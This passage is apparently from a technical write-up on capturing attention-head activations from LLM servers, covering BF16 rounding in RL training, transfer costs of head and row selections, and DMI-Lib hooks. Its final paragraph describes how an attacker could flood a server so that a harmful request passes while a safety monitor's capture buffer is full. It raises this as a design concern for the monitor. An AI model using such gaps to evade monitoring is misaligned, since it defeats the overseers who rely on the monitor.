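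Rounding needs more care when researchers observe heads during reinforcement learning, where one program often generates the responses and another recomputes their probabilities for training. Ke and colleagues trained four Qwen-family models this way in BF16, and all four improved at first and then collapsed. Keeping 32-bit intermediates when the training program normalised and rotated queries and keys, as the generating program did, was enough to prevent the collapse. A hook between normalisation and rotation in the generating program could change the training run, because it would restore or remove part of the mismatch between the two programs, depending on how the training program rounds.

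### Choosing heads, rows and requests before capture

Discarding data on the host doesn't help, because by then they have already crossed the link. The selection has to happen on the GPU. For Llama-3.1-8B and a prompt of 16,384 tokens, the options differ enormously:

| Selected part of the patterns | Size | Time on the link |
|---|---|---|
| All heads, all rows | 512 GiB | 8.6 s |
| One layer, all rows | 16 GiB | 0.27 s |
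| One head, all rows | 512 MiB | 8 ms |
| All heads, last row | 32 MiB | 0.5 ms |
| One head, last row | 32 KiB | Under 1 µs, plus the delay of starting a transfer |

The queries and keys of every layer total 5 GiB, which takes 0.08 seconds to move. A researcher can rebuild any of these selections from them later, so exporting them makes sense when it isn't yet clear which heads will matter. FlashInspect's thresholded lists could take more space if they cover the whole prompt, up to 12.5 GiB at a threshold of 0.01, although real prompts would usually need less.

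DMI-Lib lets users choose hooks before a run starts. Hooks they leave out never enter the CUDA graph, so they take no time. In one test, DMI-Lib's overhead ranged from 0.4% to 16.9%, depending on how many hooks were on. But a hook on a layer's queries copies the queries of every head. Since users can place a hook anywhere in a PyTorch model, they can select the heads and tokens they want and hook the smaller tensor. The selection has to be part of the model's GPU code, because running it in Python would interrupt the CUDA graph.

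It is also best to choose requests in advance, because dropping the newest ones whenever the ring fills up leaves too few from when the server was busy. An evaluator measuring how often a head behaves in a certain way can draw request numbers at random beforehand and have DMI-Lib keep only those. A safety monitor must cover every request, because an attacker could flood the server and send the harmful request while the ring is full. It therefore has to capture so little data per request that the link never fills.
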